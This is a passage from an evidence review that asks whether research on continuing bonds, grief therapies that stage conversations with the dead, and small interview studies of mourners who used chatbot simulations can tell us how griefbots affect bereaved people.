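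The order of events makes a causal explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. Loneliness, for example, could drive both grief and proximity-seeking. The ordinary cross-lagged model also mixes differences between people with changes within one person. A newer version, the random-intercept model, separates out each person's usual level. Janshen and Eisma (2024), in *Bidirectional associations between prolonged grief symptoms and depressive, anxiety, and posttraumatic stress*, found eight studies that tracked how grief and related symptoms affect each other over time, and only two of them used the newer version. Smith and colleagues used the ordinary one, so their result may partly reflect that people who generally seek a lot of closeness also generally grieve hard, and only partly that a given widower gets worse after a month of handling his wife's things.

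Smith and colleagues designed their questionnaire to measure unhelpful coping. Its items include feeling *compelled* to touch things the dead person touched, and neglecting other things because of time spent on memorials and similar activities. Someone who looks at a photograph over breakfast and then goes to work would score low. The finding therefore applies to closeness that has already become compulsive or started to displace other parts of life.

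### Yearning as a form of craving

In late 2025, in *Desire Thinking as a Cognitive Mechanism of Yearning after Bereavement*, Comtesse and Smith used the same 275 people to examine what drives mourners to seek closeness. They borrowed a model from addiction research in which thoughts of a drink intrude from time to time, and the craving grows when the person pictures the drink and rehearses reasons to have it. Psychologists call this picturing and rehearsing "desire thinking", and in an earlier experiment, prompting people to do it increased their craving.

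Comtesse and Smith adapted a desire-thinking questionnaire for mourners and found that its items fell into two groups. The first, which they call imaginal reunion, covers picturing oneself with the dead person now and imagining how that would feel. These items are not about dying. The second, elaborative efforts, includes thinking about the person to the point of exhaustion and silently repeating that one wants them back.

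Both kinds of desire thinking predicted yearning six months later, with coefficients of 0.19 for imaginal reunion and 0.31 for elaborative efforts. Yearning in turn predicted proximity-seeking at the last survey, at 0.22 and 0.21 in the two models. Once the researchers took yearning into account, neither kind of desire thinking had a significant direct effect on proximity-seeking. The indirect effects through yearning were weak, at 0.04 and 0.07. The researchers also measured yearning with a single question, and both kinds of desire thinking correlated so strongly with proximity-seeking, at up to 0.79, that it is hard to treat them as separate things.

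The idea is still worth testing on griefbots, because a griefbot does part of the imagining for the mourner. A widow who would otherwise have to imagine how her husband talked can read an imitation on her screen. If yearning works like craving, the exchange could leave her wanting more and bring her back to the app. Or it could ease the yearning, as a phone call does when someone misses a friend. The model was built for things a person can obtain, such as a drink, and it doesn't clearly predict the effect of imitating something that is gone for good.

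### Looking at a photograph

Proximity-seeking looks less troubling in Eisma and Lenferink's Dutch survey, which sorted 288 mourners into three groups, than in the Oxford study. The researchers counted people as high on proximity-seeking if they scored at or above the questionnaire's midpoint. High scores were most common in the group that sought closeness but avoided little, at 83%, compared with 60% in the group that was high on both proximity-seeking and avoidance.

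The first of these groups, the people most likely to cherish belongings and visit graves, averaged 59 on the TGI-SR+, below the threshold of 70 for clinically relevant grief. The group that did little of either averaged 47, and the second group averaged 82. The boundaries between the groups were fairly blurred. Across the whole sample, proximity-seeking correlated much more weakly with grief symptoms (0.33) than yearning (0.74) or rumination (0.77) did.

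The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different behaviour. The Dutch questionnaire measured how often people did ordinary things such as looking at photographs or talking about the dead person with friends, not whether they felt compelled to do them. If that difference explains the results, counting a griefbot user's sessions may be less informative than asking whether the user feels able to skip one.

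Questionnaires also depend on people knowing and admitting what they do. The experiment in *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased* measured behaviour directly. The 72 participants had each lost someone at least a year earlier, and each sent the researchers two portraits of that person. In the laboratory they viewed a series of pictures on a screen as if leafing through an album, pressing the space bar when they had looked long enough. The series included the portraits, pictures of strangers of a similar age and the same gender, and landscapes. They then saw the portraits again with a word such as "death" or "grave" added.

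Mourners looked at a plain portrait of the dead person for about nine seconds on average, and at a stranger for about two. Those with more severe grief tended to look at the dead person longer. The link was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 0 means the rankings by grief and viewing time are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly. Grief symptoms had no significant link with time spent looking at strangers or landscapes, and depressive symptoms had none with viewing time for any kind of picture.

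The researchers had also expected people with severe grief to turn away quickly from the portraits that carried a word about death, but they did not find this. The correlation between grief severity and viewing time was 0.14, which was not significant and was in the opposite direction from avoidance. This counts somewhat against the idea that people with severe grief avoid the fact of the death, but the test was gentle. The participants had already seen each portrait without a word, and their average grief score was only about 45. The experiment also can't show whether looking for longer makes grief worse, because the researchers measured both on the same day.

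### Internalised and externalised bonds

Field's theory predicts that internalised bonds help mourners and that externalised ones are a sign of trouble. In *Still With Me?*, Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) tested this on 364 bereaved Germans, using a translation of Field and Filanosky's scale. Ten of its items cover internalised bonds and six cover externalised ones, such as imagining that the dead person might suddenly appear as though still alive.

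Internalised and externalised bonds were both associated with complicated grief and with personal growth after the loss. The researchers had expected internalised bonds to be linked mainly with growth and externalised bonds mainly with complicated grief. Among the women, who made up 90% of the sample, the correlation with complicated grief was 0.35 for externalised bonds and 0.32 for internalised ones. Across the whole sample, the correlations with personal growth were 0.18 and 0.17, respectively. Among the 35 men, internalised bonds had the stronger correlation with complicated grief, at 0.58, but 35 men are too few to support a firm conclusion.

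Externalised bonds, unlike internalised ones, were stronger in people who had lost someone to a violent death and in people who felt responsible for the death, though both effects were small. Hewson and colleagues list several other studies in which externalised bonds were more closely linked with distress, so the German result doesn't overturn the theory by itself, but it does make it risky to assume that internalised bonds are healthy and externalised ones are not.

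Over a third of the participants had lost a child, and their average of 32 on the Inventory of Complicated Grief was above the threshold of 25. The researchers questioned everyone once. A father who thinks every day about what his daughter taught him may score high on both the internalised bond and complicated grief because he lost her, without either causing the other.

### Sensing the dead as present

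Some mourners report seeing, hearing, smelling or being touched by a dead person, or just feeling that they are nearby. Kamp, Steffen and colleagues (2020) proposed a name for these experiences in the title of their paper, *Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement*. Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *The Phenomenology of Bereavement*, write that 40% to 70% of bereaved spouses report such experiences.

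Much of the research relies on people's own accounts of what the experience was like and whether it helped. For *The phenomenology and impact of hallucinations concerning the deceased* (2021), Elsaesser, Roe and colleagues surveyed 1,004 people in English, French and Spanish. Contact most commonly came during sleep, though many people also described it through touch, sight, sound or smell. The researchers sought out people who had had such contact, so the survey can't show how common it is or how those people fare compared with other mourners.

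The most encouraging figures come from a survey of people bereaved by suicide, described in *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* (Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen, 2022). In the survey, 63% had what the researchers called spiritual experiences of the dead person, most often dreams. Of the participants, 74.5% found such experiences helpful and 4.8% harmful. Goodall and colleagues rated the survey's quality as poor, mainly because it used a selected sample and relied on self-reports. *Consequences of Unexplained Experiences in the Context of Bereavement* (Mäkikomsi, Terkamo-Moisio and colleagues, 2021) analysed 408 accounts from 181 mourners and found that some people felt better after their experiences and others felt worse.

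People often keep quiet about these experiences for fear of seeming mad. Many are also unsure what happened. Hewson and colleagues describe widowers who wavered between thinking their mind was playing tricks and thinking they had received a sign from heaven. This uncertainty let them hope for another contact. People who gave the experience a spiritual meaning tended to find it comforting, unless they concluded that the dead person was unhappy or stuck somewhere.

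Very little of this research follows people over time. A 2022 study that Hewson and colleagues summarise compared mourners who heard or saw the dead with mourners who did not. Six months after the death, those who had these experiences were lonelier and had more symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress, but by 18 months their distress had eased along much the same course as the other group's. This fits the idea that people hear or see the dead when their grief is intense, and it gives little reason to think that the experience itself keeps them from recovering.

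### Are the questionnaires measuring the same thing twice?

Nearly all of these studies face the objection that their measures of bonds and grief overlap. A questionnaire about bonds may measure how much a person longs to be near the one who died, and a questionnaire about grief measures the same longing, because yearning is a core symptom. The two scores are then bound to rise together. Hewson and colleagues mention a related view, that a continuing bond is one way grief shows itself. If so, it makes little sense to test whether bonds cause grief.

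The overlap is easy to find in the questionnaires. The Inventory of Complicated Grief, which Hopf and colleagues used, has items about hearing the dead person's voice and seeing them, experiences that the externalised bond scale is also meant to measure. The Oxford proximity-seeking scale has an item about spending a lot of time thinking about joining the dead person in the afterlife, which many clinicians would treat as a sign of severe grief or suicide risk rather than as a way of coping.

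Eisma and Nguyen dealt with part of the problem by restricting their scale to visible behaviour and removing two items about yearning from the grief questionnaire. Their survey of 694 people still found a modest link between proximity-seeking and symptoms. Proximity-seeking accounted for 7% of the differences in grief symptoms and 3% of the differences in depressive symptoms, beyond what age, education, time since the death and cause of death explained.

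Following people over time only partly solves the problem of telling whether proximity-seeking affects grief. Suppose that proximity-seeking and grief symptoms are two imperfect measures of a single condition. Each would pick up something the other missed in the first survey, and so would help predict the other in the next. That alone could produce the two-way pattern that Smith and colleagues found, even if proximity-seeking, such as handling a dead wife's scarf, had no effect on grief. To rule this out, researchers would need to change how much closeness people seek and see whether their grief changes. The researchers who ran the picture experiment knew of no trial that had tested the effect of reducing such behaviour on its own.

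The picture experiment is the best evidence against the objection, since the time someone takes to press a space bar shares no wording with a grief questionnaire. Its correlation of 0.32 is almost identical to the 0.33 that Eisma and Lenferink found with questionnaires. Overlapping items probably inflate the very high correlations, such as the one for yearning, but they can't account for the whole link between severe grief and closeness to the dead. It is still unclear whether staying close makes grief more severe or severe grief makes people stay close.

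### What may apply to griefbots

The findings most likely to apply to griefbots are those that depend on the mourner rather than on the object. In the Oxford study, more severe grief predicted more proximity-seeking at both follow-ups. A griefbot is another way to seek closeness, so people with severe grief will probably use it more. A company would therefore be wrong to credit its product for the good health of light users.

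The result on sudden deaths may also apply to griefbots. Michael Bommer knew he was dying and helped make his own simulation, so his wife had time to prepare. Someone who uploads a brother's messages a month after he died in a car crash had no time to prepare, and if Stroebe and colleagues are right, a strong bond is more likely to go with lasting trouble in that case. Hewson and colleagues report that bonds became more comforting once the mourner had resolved unfinished business with the dead person. But the conversations and experiences they describe came from the mourners themselves, and a griefbot could as easily reopen a quarrel as end it.

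People who used online memorials feared that they would lose the dead person again if content was deleted. Griefbot users seem likely to feel this fear at least as strongly, because a griefbot can disappear when a subscription lapses or a company closes.

The size of any effect is much harder to guess, because a griefbot differs from a photograph in ways that could matter a great deal. For one thing, a photograph soon has nothing new to show. People in the picture experiment moved on after about nine seconds, though nobody hurried them. A griefbot produces something new each time and may end its message with a question, so people can spend far longer with it than with an album. None of these studies measured that much contact.

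A photograph also can't respond when the mourner cries, so she has to calm herself or ring her sister. In the picture experiment, the researchers asked people whom they would most want to turn to when upset or when they had good news, and where on that list they would place the dead person if they could. Those who placed the dead person higher had more severe grief and looked at the portraits for longer. A portrait can't fill that role, but a griefbot can come much closer because it replies with sympathy at any hour. A mourner who gets what she needs from it has less reason to ring her sister.

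Because a griefbot replies, it could be both more helpful and more harmful than a photograph. It can ask a widower how his first week back at work went, but it can also upset him with something he didn't know, which a photograph is unlikely to do. Goodall and colleagues found that when people bereaved by suicide had bad experiences of a continuing bond, these tended to be outside their control, such as learning facts that did not fit their picture of the dead person. A griefbot can cause the same kind of experience, and the "fact" may be invented.

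Sensed presences are a better comparison in this respect, since the dead person sometimes speaks. But a widow usually can't summon her husband's voice at will, and whatever it says comes from her own mind. The paper on the picture experiment suggests using videos and voice recordings in future studies, which would be closer to a conversation than a still portrait is. Researchers could also add a griefbot's replies to the same task and measure how long people with severe grief take to press the space bar.

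## Trials of therapies that stage a conversation with the dead

Follow-up studies can't settle whether closeness to the dead makes grief worse, because mourners decide how close to stay. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. In some therapies for prolonged grief, patients are asked to talk with the dead person and supply the replies. Researchers have run randomised trials of several such therapies, and these trials are the nearest thing to experimental evidence about griefbots.

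### Complicated grief treatment, step by step

The psychiatrist Katherine Shear and her colleagues developed the best-tested of these therapies, complicated grief treatment, now called prolonged grief disorder therapy. It has 16 sessions, usually a week apart. *Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (2022), a set of slides from Columbia University's Center for Prolonged Grief, explains how to run it.

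The first three sessions are preparation. The patient talks about the relationship and the loss, starts a daily diary of how strong the grief is, and thinks about what they would want from life if their grief were manageable. They bring a friend or relative to the third session.

In the fourth session the patient closes their eyes, pictures the moment they learned of the death, and tells the story from there for about ten minutes. The therapist asks for a distress rating every couple of minutes and otherwise says very little. The Center tells therapists not to offer comfort or try to relieve the pain during the telling. Afterwards the two spend ten minutes discussing what the patient noticed. The patient then puts the story away, for example by imagining that they rewind a tape of it and put it back on a shelf, and plans something enjoyable for later that day. The patient takes a recording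 home and listens to it daily. Therapist and patient repeat the exercise in three to six sessions.

From the fifth session, the patient also goes back to things they have been avoiding, starting with moderately painful ones. The Center's examples include sleeping in one's own bed, baking cookies and reading the doctor's sympathy note. The patient fills out questionnaires about memories after making progress in accepting the death. The early ones cover happy memories, and a later one covers what was annoying about the person and how life is easier now.

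The imaginal conversation usually takes place in the eleventh session or later. The patient closes their eyes and imagines being with the dead person shortly after the death. They know the person has died but imagine that he or she can hear and answer. They say or ask whatever they like, then reply as the dead person, alternating between the two roles for 10 to 20 minutes. The therapist takes a distress rating before and after, and the two discuss the experience for about ten minutes. Some patients do the exercise more than once.

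The widow with the griefbot might use this exercise to apologize to her husband for going home to sleep on the night he died. She would then have to answer as him, much as Carol supplies Joseph's side of their conversations, but in a scene that starts from his death.

### Three trials of the whole treatment

In a 2005 trial, Shear's group first tested the treatment against interpersonal psychotherapy, a standard treatment for depression that focuses on a person's relationships. MDedge, a medical news service, gives the response rates. *Treatment of complicated grief in elderly persons* (2014) repeated the comparison in people aged 50 or over, with an average age of 66. *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (2016), by Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, reported a larger trial in which four groups received the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, each with or without the therapy.

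| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Responded to complicated grief treatment | Responded to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 95 | Interpersonal psychotherapy | 51% | 28% |
| 2014 | 151 | Interpersonal psychotherapy | 70.5% | 32.0% |
| 2016 | 395 in four groups | Placebo in both groups, with or without the therapy | 82.5% | 54.8% |

A response generally meant that an independent evaluator rated the person as much or very much improved. In the 2014 trial, one extra person responded for every two or three who received complicated grief treatment instead of interpersonal psychotherapy. In the 2016 trial, adding citalopram to the therapy barely changed the response rate (83.7%), but it reduced depressive symptoms further. Suicidal thoughts declined much more among people who had the therapy than among those who did not.

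More than half of the people on placebo alone improved, which seems remarkable for a group bereaved a median of 2.3 years earlier. But everyone in the trial also learned about grief, monitored their own and was encouraged to take up activities, and according to NEJM Journal Watch, the clinicians who managed the pills gave support informed by the therapy. The gap between 82.5% and 54.8% therefore reflects whatever the full therapy adds to this basic support, including the imaginal conversation but also the retelling of the death, the return to avoided places, the memory work and many more hours with a therapist.

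In total, the three trials assigned 318 people to a treatment that included an imaginal conversation, and they did better than the comparison groups. Pretending to talk with the dead is evidently compatible with recovery when it comes late in a structured therapy. The trials can't show how much the pretending contributed. More than a decade after the first trial, MDedge reported that researchers still did not understand well how the treatment works.

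### What facing the death adds

An Australian trial comes closer to separating the effects of the therapy's components. In *Treating Prolonged Grief Disorder*, Bryant, Kenny and colleagues (2017) followed up 80 patients who had been bereaved almost four years earlier on average. All attended ten weekly group sessions of cognitive-behavioural therapy and four individual sessions, and were randomly assigned to one of two groups for the individual sessions. One group relived the death aloud for 40 minutes at a time, describing what they had felt, thought and sensed, while the other talked with the therapist about anything they wished.

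Six months after treatment, 14.8% of the patients who had relived the death and completed treatment still had the disorder, compared with 37.9% of those who had the open-ended sessions. The advantage persisted after two years, at an estimated 1.15 standard deviations. The size of that later advantage is uncertain because the researchers reached only 41 of the 80 patients, though the missing patients had looked much like the others at earlier assessments.

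In three of the group sessions, patients in both arms wrote letters to the dead person about things left unsettled, so the groups differed only in whether they relived the death. That fits the cognitive-behavioural model, in which avoiding the fact of the death prolongs grief, and it gives some reason to worry about a simulated husband who never mentions having died.

A later trial makes the case for confronting the death less clear. Rosner, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Grief-Specific Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Present-Centered Therapy*, randomly assigned 212 patients at four German clinics to one of two treatments. In the grief-specific therapy, patients confronted the worst moment of the loss, questioned their beliefs about it and, in one exercise, walked to the grave. Present-centred therapy offered a supportive relationship and help with everyday problems. Grief eased greatly in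 both groups, but at the end of treatment it had eased by 0.31 standard deviations more with the grief-specific therapy. The main test came a year after patients entered the trial, when the difference was 0.28 and no longer statistically significant. Patients who had received the grief-specific therapy were less depressed, however.

Earlier studies had hinted at this. In *Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy*, the plan for the German trial, Rosner, Rimane and colleagues (2018) mentioned a small trial suggesting that helping people resume activities might be enough. Bryant and colleagues describe an internet study in which a programme based on resuming activities and one based on confronting the loss both reduced grief more than a waiting list did.

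The comparison group strongly affects how impressive such results look. Buck, Cairns and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learned in a Community-Based, Randomized Controlled Trial*, tested four sessions of Accelerated Resolution Therapy, which uses exposure and mental imagery, on 54 older caregivers. Scores on the Inventory of Complicated Grief fell by 22.8 points with the therapy and by 4.3 on the waiting list. A griefbot company's trial against a waiting list would probably produce a flattering result, because people given almost any attention improve more than people left waiting.

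Working directly on the loss may bring lasting benefits. In *Which therapy works best to treat prolonged grief disorder?*, Gilbert describes a trial at UNSW Sydney that compared grief-focused cognitive-behavioural therapy with mindfulness training in 100 patients. Both helped during the 11 weeks of treatment. Six months later, patients in the grief-focused group had continued to improve, while those in the mindfulness group had tended to relapse. Relief after a few weeks of using a griefbot would therefore be weak evidence that it helps in the long run.

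The German trial suggests that support with everyday life helps nearly as much as confronting the death, so a nightly chat with a griefbot about the day might help too. But the patients got that support from a living therapist who did not claim to be the person they had lost. An ordinary chatbot could ask a widow about her day just as well. To show that imitating her husband adds any benefit, researchers would have to compare the griefbot with a chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone.

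### The empty chair

The imaginal conversation resembles an older exercise in which the patient speaks to an empty chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, then answers from that person's point of view. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a session that Robert Neimeyer held with Maria, a 45-year-old woman grieving a terminated pregnancy. Maria told her daughter that she had been afraid of not being what the child needed, but had still loved her. Neimeyer suggested saying it in the present tense, and Maria repeated, "I do love you". She then hesitated and began to talk about what she had needed at the time, including more commitment from her husband.

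Neimeyer's one suggestion changed only the tense of the verb, and Maria decided where to go next. The present tense described Maria's love, which had continued, and did not suggest that the daughter was alive somewhere.

Hatherley and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that the exercise reduces symptoms of complicated grief. One is the 2005 trial of complicated grief treatment, in which the conversation was a small part. Another tested an integrated group therapy for people bereaved by COVID-19, and the third was an open trial of the empty-chair task, without a randomised comparison group. *Emotion-focused therapy in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder* (Gamoneda, Caperos and colleagues, September 2026) describes a stronger test of the approach behind that open trial, a planned randomised trial that will compare emotion-focused therapy with self-help in 128 adults. Because it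 will test the whole therapy, even a clear benefit could not be attributed to the conversation alone.

None of these trials tests the staged conversation separately from the rest of the therapy. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*, a feasibility trial, used the imaginary conversation from complicated grief treatment, but both groups received the same components in different formats, so it could not isolate the conversation's effect either. In principle, researchers could isolate it without much difficulty by giving everyone the first ten sessions of complicated grief treatment, then randomly assigning patients to have the conversation or spend the same time on something else. The effect of one 15-minute exercise is probably small, though, so such a trial might need several hundred patients.

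### Virtual reality and deepfakes

In the therapies above, patients have to imagine the dead person's face and voice. Virtual reality and deepfakes can simulate both. In the best-known virtual encounter, shown in the 2020 South Korean television documentary *Meeting You*, Jang Ji-Sung interacted with a simulation of her daughter Na-yeon, who had died of cancer at seven. A broadcast about one mother can show that such a meeting is possible and very moving, but not how it affects grief in the following months.

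In one form of deepfake therapy, software makes the therapist look like the dead person while the therapist does the talking. The therapist can stop, change the subject or end the illusion as soon as the patient seems overwhelmed, and there is no language model that might produce something cruel or bizarre. But the therapist has to invent the dead person's words, often after only a few hours with the patient, so a patient who asks a question hears what the therapist thinks is a good answer.

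Hatherley and colleagues think a griefbot has two advantages over a deepfake session. It draws on what the dead person wrote, so it can imitate their way of talking and may have more information about their life. The patient can also help to build it, whereas the therapist creates the portrayal in a deepfake session. The second advantage seems weaker, since a therapist could ask the son before the session to write down what his father used to say.

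### A proposal to use griefbots in therapy

Hatherley and colleagues, who work on the philosophy of AI, make the most detailed case for bringing griefbots into the clinic. They propose "therapeutic postmortem avatars", griefbots that a mental health professional recommends or oversees and that serve a therapeutic goal. Their example is Eric, a man in his twenties who has recently lost his mother. Using a griefbot of her counts as therapy if his therapist suggests that he make one, talk to it over the coming week, and keep a journal for them to discuss. It doesn't count if he builds one on his own and finds it comforting, or if he comes to depend on it and sees a therapist to break that dependence.

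Hatherley and colleagues describe two uses for griefbots. In one, the griefbot takes over the dead person's side of the empty-chair exercise. A therapist might start with a letter to the dead person, then move to the empty chair, and finally introduce the griefbot, so that the person seems more present at each step. They liken this to graduated exposure, in which a patient approaches something feared in small steps. The other use is "soft goodbyes", where someone uses a griefbot early in grief and gradually gives it up.

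The other use is to build the griefbot as a form of art therapy. Eric would have to decide how his mother talked, what she found funny and which of her contradictions to keep, much as another patient might choose pictures for a scrapbook. Current services limit this by offering menus of preset traits. This use seems to depend less than the first on the technology working well, because Eric could get much of the benefit from writing the description even if he never switched the griefbot on.

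The comparison with exposure is weaker because patients in the Australian trial confronted the death, whereas Eric's three steps bring him gradually closer to his mother as she was when alive. He could complete all of them without thinking about the hospital. The steps might still be useful practice for a man who avoids anything that reminds him of his mother, but someone who already spends hours every day with her photographs and voicemails would be doing more of the same.

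The trials also don't cover soft goodbyes. Patients in the 2016 and Australian trials had typically lost someone years earlier, and those in complicated grief treatment had the imaginal conversation only months into it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a griefbot early in grief could make prolonged grief disorder less likely, but the trials tested treatments for people who already had severe, lasting grief, not ways to prevent it.

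#### Who should not take part

Therapists already advise against imaginal exercises for some patients, and Hatherley and colleagues would apply the same limits to griefbots. They would exclude people with severe traumatic stress or symptoms of delusion, and people whose religious convictions rule out a purely symbolic conversation with the dead. The concern is that these patients may lose the shared understanding that the conversation is make-believe, which a therapist could help to maintain.

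Shear and colleagues excluded people with psychosis, mania, cognitive impairment or substance abuse. Bryant and colleagues excluded people at severe risk of suicide or with a history of psychosis, because treatment might make their condition worse. People in any of these groups can use a griefbot app, but the trials provide no evidence of how they would fare.

Hatherley and colleagues write that present griefbots are neither medically advisable nor ethically ready for clinical use, and that researchers still lack the evidence to tell whether they help patients, harm them or make no difference. Their case for eventually using griefbots in therapy depends on how closely griefbots resemble exercises that therapists already use.

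### The exercise and the griefbot compared

| | Imaginal conversation in complicated grief treatment | Griefbot in therapy, as proposed | Griefbot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the dead person's words | The patient | A language model, from material the patient may help choose | A language model |
| How often | Once or a few times, for 10 to 20 minutes | As the therapist advises, perhaps over a week at home | Whenever the user likes |
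| Whether the user faces the death | Yes, in earlier sessions and in the scene itself | Only if the therapist builds it in | Only if the user or the maker brings it up |
| Who watches for distress | A therapist in the room | A therapist, in the session or afterwards | Usually nobody, apart from any automatic safeguards |
| How it ends | With a discussion, in a therapy with a fixed end | The therapist can phase it out | When the user stops or the service closes |

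The most important difference is probably who writes the words. When a patient speaks as her dead sister, she has to work out what her sister would have thought, and she may discover that she can imagine being forgiven. She doesn't have to do this to read a griefbot's reply. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the standard exercise is a structured form of self-reflection, while a griefbot's answers don't come from the patient's memory or imagination. They think an unexpected answer could be either productive or destabilising, and they mention Christi Angel, a practising Christian, whose simulation of her dead partner generated a message saying that he was in hell.

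How often someone uses a griefbot would matter even if its replies were perfect. A widow who chats with one every night has 112 conversations in 16 weeks, compared with one or two in complicated grief treatment. Patients in that treatment do have a daily exercise, but in it they listen to their own account of the death. After a loss, people commonly feel that the dead person might reappear. The Center for Prolonged Grief warns that this hope gives some respite from grief but eventually adds to the longing. A griefbot used every night could keep renewing that hope.

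The therapist monitors distress to adjust the exercises as well as to guard against emergencies. In one of the Center's training scenarios, Margie has agreed to sit with her baby's blanket for three minutes a day. She does so twice, feels very little, and then pushes herself to sort through a whole box of baby clothes. Her distress rises to between 90 and 100 out of 100, and she stops practising for the rest of the week. At the next session the therapist sees her ratings and can suggest a smaller step. A griefbot might detect that Margie was upset if she wrote to it, but it would have no record of the plan unless someone had designed it to keep one.

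Eric's week at home falls between these cases. His therapist will read his journal, but may not learn until the next session that he spent four hours a night with the griefbot. Complicated grief treatment includes closer supervision of homework, even though that homework involves no simulation. The therapist arranges to speak with the patient by phone on the first day the patient listens to their recording.

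### How far the results transfer

The trials undermine the broadest objection to griefbots, that any pretended conversation with the dead must hold mourners back. Hundreds of people entered treatments that included such a conversation, and most got better. But the response rates of 70% or 80% are not evidence for griefbots, because they come from a 16-session therapy in which the conversation takes about 15 minutes.

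The results apply best to a griefbot that a therapist uses in the room, late in treatment, with a patient who has already told the story of the death several times. Even then, it's an open question whether the model's replies would be better than the patient's own. The trials offer weak support for the proposal to let Eric use one alone for a week, and almost none for unsupervised nightly use. They don't show that such use is harmful either, since no group in them did anything similar.

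Some of what therapists do might still be worth copying in griefbots. A company could have its griefbot acknowledge the death from the start, ask the user to write some of the replies, and limit the number of conversations. Each change would bring the product closer to the therapeutic exercise, and researchers could test each one separately. The changes would probably also make the product less pleasant to use, so companies may not adopt them without pressure.

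The trials do not support reunion narratives. A patient who speaks as her dead husband in an imaginal conversation could have him ask her to join him, but a therapist would be present and could stop the exercise and ask whether she was thinking of suicide.

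## Studies and accounts of people who talked with a simulated dead person

None of the therapy trials used a griefbot. Most direct evidence about people who have talked with one comes from three small interview studies. Journalists and film-makers have also followed a few mourners.

### How the three studies worked

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots while grieving. They recruited through social media, Reddit and chatbot forums, with help from the developers of Project December and of Replika, a companion app. The research team included Prigerson and Neimeyer. Four of the ten mourners had set up a chatbot to speak as someone they had lost, and at least two more sometimes treated a Replika character as the person they had lost. The other four talked about their loss with a Replika friend or romantic partner.

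*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) is the Fudan University study in which a woman could not place her simulated grandmother's story about a scarf. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked with a simulation for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance.

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues recruited 16 people willing to try a griefbot and watched them use one. Each participant described a dead relative or friend in a short survey, then chatted over Zoom with two versions of the griefbot for about 20 minutes each. One version spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them in the third person ("her favourite flower was the tulip"). The researchers varied which version came first and interviewed everyone afterwards. An operator with the camera off pasted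 each message into ChatGPT, checked GPT-4's reply, edited it lightly if necessary and pasted it back. This took 60 to 90 seconds per reply, so each chat could include at most 20 replies.

| | Xygkou and colleagues | Li and Lan | Manning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 men, 1 woman | 20 women, 6 men | 16 people aged 22 to 50 |
| Whom they had lost | 4 fathers or stepfathers, 2 partners, 2 siblings, 2 friends or colleagues | 13 grandparents, 7 parents, 6 others | 10 grandparents, 6 others |
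| Chatbot | Replika, Project December, one home-made | Mostly general-purpose chatbots | GPT-4, through an operator |
| Time spent with it | From a few hours to years of occasional use | 1 to 24 months | About 40 minutes |
| Comparison | None | None | Two versions, same people |
| Grief questionnaire | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Nobody in these studies had talked with a simulation of a husband, wife or child. The closest cases were two people who had lost a partner they were not married to. (Manning and colleagues are inconsistent about whom two participants had lost, so their counts are approximate.) The widow who asks her husband's griefbot about his day is therefore still hypothetical, even though widows and widowers are among the people griefbot companies most obviously aim to serve.

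### Comfort, and where it came from

Most participants spoke well of the experience. Xygkou and colleagues describe the feedback as almost overwhelmingly positive, and most of the people Li and Lan interviewed said the chats brought emotional relief.

Many of the reasons people gave for using these chatbots have little to do with imitation of the dead. They could talk at night, without being judged, and return to the subject as often as they wanted. When one of Li and Lan's participants talked to a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend told her that what was done was done and she had to move forward. The one woman in Xygkou and colleagues' study used a simulation of her father late in the evening, partly because she worried about annoying her family and friends by repeating herself. She said that talking to them had been more effective than using the simulation.

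People whose chatbots did not imitate anyone described much the same benefits. One man told his Replika that he missed his stepfather, and it responded as he would have expected a supportive friend to. A widower who used Replika as a romantic partner said he had been suicidal and believed the chatbot had saved his life. He later started going to his parents' house for coffee and eating in restaurants again. He might have recovered anyway, but his account suggests that a chatbot can help a lonely mourner a good deal without imitating the person who died.

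Imitation seems to matter more when people have something unresolved with the person who died. One man who had never been close to his father used Project December to find out what his father might have said if they had ever talked openly. He knew it was a simulation and found it "strangely therapeutic". A participant in China felt guilty for having thought that death might relieve her grandmother's suffering. She called the simulated grandmother, talked about it and felt forgiven, although she knew the forgiveness was not real.

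A chatbot playing a loving grandmother will say it forgives almost anything, so this woman could learn little about her actual grandmother from the reply. In an imaginal conversation, she would have had to find the words of forgiveness herself. The relief may still have been worth having, but Li and Lan spoke to her only once, so nobody knows whether it lasted or whether she had to keep returning to the chatbot for it.

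Two of Xygkou and colleagues' participants used a griefbot in ways that continuing bonds theorists would probably welcome. One said he used the bot to refresh his memory so that he could connect with what he remembered, not with the bot itself. The other, a software engineer, had trained his own chatbot on conversations with his father. On special days his elder daughter, who never met her grandfather, talks with it and then brings her father the questions it couldn't answer. This is close to Tony Walter's idea that families build a biography of the dead by talking about them, and it works partly because the chatbot can't answer everything. Li and Lan, by contrast, describe griefbots as a private space where people can grieve without others knowing.

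### Tone mattered more than facts

Manning and colleagues' participants judged the simulation mainly by how it talked. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and he could not get back into the conversation. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment, from her simulated grandmother but found the other Spanish phrases jarring. Another participant found the replies too long and dry, more like emails than texts. One woman recognised her grandmother in the third-person version because it delivered monologues, as her grandmother used to.

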